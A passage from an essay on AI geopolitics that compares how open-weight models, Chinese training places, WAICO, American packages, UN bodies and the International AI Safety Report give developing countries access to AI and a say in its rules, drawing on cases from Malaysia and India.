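But the Dialogue produces very little that could bind those countries or companies. According to the United Nations, the co-chairs write a summary that includes suggestions for action from the Dialogue's thematic discussions. A delegate from Ghana can put a demand on record and find allies for it, but no company has to respond. A seat also doesn't provide any computing power. Guterres called in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Brazil alone plans to spend about $4 billion on AI over four years, according to Yao.

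The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and covers a narrower subject. It came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, and Britain provides the staff.

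The International AI Safety Report is a public good in the strict sense. Anyone can read, copy and translate it, and a health ministry that cannot afford its own review of the research can use this one. The second edition was published without US endorsement, which suggests that a single power cannot withdraw the report. But it makes no policy recommendations, and the countries that nominate its advisers do not control what laboratories disclose to its authors. It can help a regulator ask a supplier better questions, but it gives the regulator no power to compel answers.

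### How the offers compare

| Offer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can recipients run and change it? | Do they share in decisions? | Does it narrow the gap? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Future releases only | Yes, if they have chips | No | In use, less in building | Public good |
| China's training places | Yes, until someone fills them | Graduates keep their skills | Nothing announced | Slightly | Aid |
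| WAICO | Services may depend on donors | Too early to tell | Yes, by vote | Not yet | Mostly a club good |
| American packages | Yes, in large part | In part | Only through the contract | In use | Commercial sale |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Not what they have published | Yes, the findings | Yes, but without binding force | In knowledge only | Public good |
| International AI Safety Report | Not published editions | Yes | Through nominated advisers | In knowledge only | Public good |

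No offer passes all four tests. The offers that provide the most technology give other countries little say over it, and those that do give them a say include hardly any technology. A country could combine offers, for instance by running a Chinese model on American chips and testing it with methods from the safety report. Either power may object, but combining offers is the most practical way for a poor country to use what is available.

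### Does access create means or reliance?

Supporters compare these offers with having nothing. David Gowu, president of the African technology association TICON Africa, welcomes WAICO because African countries want to build their own capacity "rather than remaining consumers" of foreign technology, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. He made the statement at WAICO's founding, so it is evidence of one African association's hopes, not of results. Zhang likewise thinks most developing countries care less about joining a bloc than about affordable tools, investment and the freedom to deal with both powers.

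Critics answer that a free model can lead to expensive dependence on its developer. Once a hospital has built its software and safety checks around one model, the easiest replacement is the same developer's next model, and the hospital gradually adopts the developer's choices as its own standards.

Both sides have a point, and a simple calculation shows how their claims are compatible. Suppose the best closed model is worth $10 million a year to a health ministry. An open model is worth $7 million and costs $3 million to run, which leaves the ministry $4 million better off. The closed supplier cannot charge more than $6 million, or the ministry will choose the open model, so the open model can save the ministry money even if the ministry never uses it.

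Now suppose the open developer stops publishing new versions, while the closed model improves until it is worth $14 million. The supplier can then charge up to $10 million, because the old open model is a weaker alternative than before, even though it works as well as it did.

Malaysia shows how a country can become less dependent on one power by relying more on the other. Yao describes it as the first country in Southeast Asia with a sovereign AI system that covers every layer. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and a national platform and laboratory have adapted Z.ai's models so that data stays under Malaysian control. An American export ban could not shut this system down. But the chips and the models both come from China, so the system is sovereign mainly in the sense that Malaysia operates it, and Malaysia would struggle to replace it alone.

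The choice also caused Malaysia diplomatic trouble. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced the Skyvast project and said it would use Huawei chips. A White House adviser presented this as a warning about the spread of Chinese AI. Within days, the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei, and the government stressed that the project was private.

**India** offers the best support for the view that access can lead to independence. In May 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released a model built on an open one from France's Mistral. By February 2026 it had trained larger models of its own from scratch. Working on Mistral's model probably taught Sarvam's engineers a good deal.

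But open weights were only part of the reason. The Indian government gave Sarvam access to about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and a separate public programme, Bhashini, has been collecting data in India's languages. India also has a very large supply of engineers. Rwanda or Laos could download the same French model but would have none of these chips, data or engineers. Sarvam's own models still needed American chips, so India became more independent in models than in hardware.

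The two cases suggest that open models help most where a government also pays for computing, local data and people. This supports Yao's idea of capacity co-building more than Xue and Chen's emphasis on what China supplies. Recipients can also use this finding to judge new offers. A local data set in Swahili, for example, will remain useful whichever model comes next, while free credits on one company's cloud expire and the user then has to pay.

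### Access, rules and the frontier

Of these offers, open-weight models do the most to give other countries access that a supplier cannot revoke. American packages may provide access more quickly in countries that lack data centres, but the US government can interrupt it. Places on training courses help people use both. Together, these offers weaken the premise that other states cannot avoid depending on the two powers, though much less for cyber defence than for ordinary work.

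**Influence over rules** comes mainly from the UN bodies and perhaps from WAICO. Marie-Therese Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) helps to explain what that influence could consist of by describing three roles for people from the Global South in AI governance. They can challenge institutions that exclude them, interpret general norms for local conditions and hold companies to those norms, and propose alternatives of their own.

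The Global Dialogue suits the first of these roles because a complaint made there reaches every government. Local interpretation depends more on domestic regulators, who need the staff and methods to test whether a model is safe in their hospitals. WAICO could become a place to develop alternatives if its members use their votes, especially on standards. So far, a country can use a seat in any of these bodies to try to persuade the two powers, but it can't overrule them.

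The six offers leave the United States and China in control of frontier AI. None gives another country the chips, money and engineers to train a leading model, or a vote on what American and Chinese laboratories build. Even the most generous offer, the release of open weights, lasts only as long as the companies and their governments allow. The $3 billion UN fund that Guterres proposed would not change who controls the frontier either, since it is less than a twentieth of what Microsoft alone spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

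Countries that cannot share control of frontier AI could still ask for more predictable access to its models and services. WAICO's founding agreement requires members to give a year's notice before leaving. Those members could ask China to promise the same notice before restricting the release of open models, and buyers of American packages could ask for a similar period before a service ends. With that notice, a government could move its hospitals to another model, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers had no time to switch models in June.
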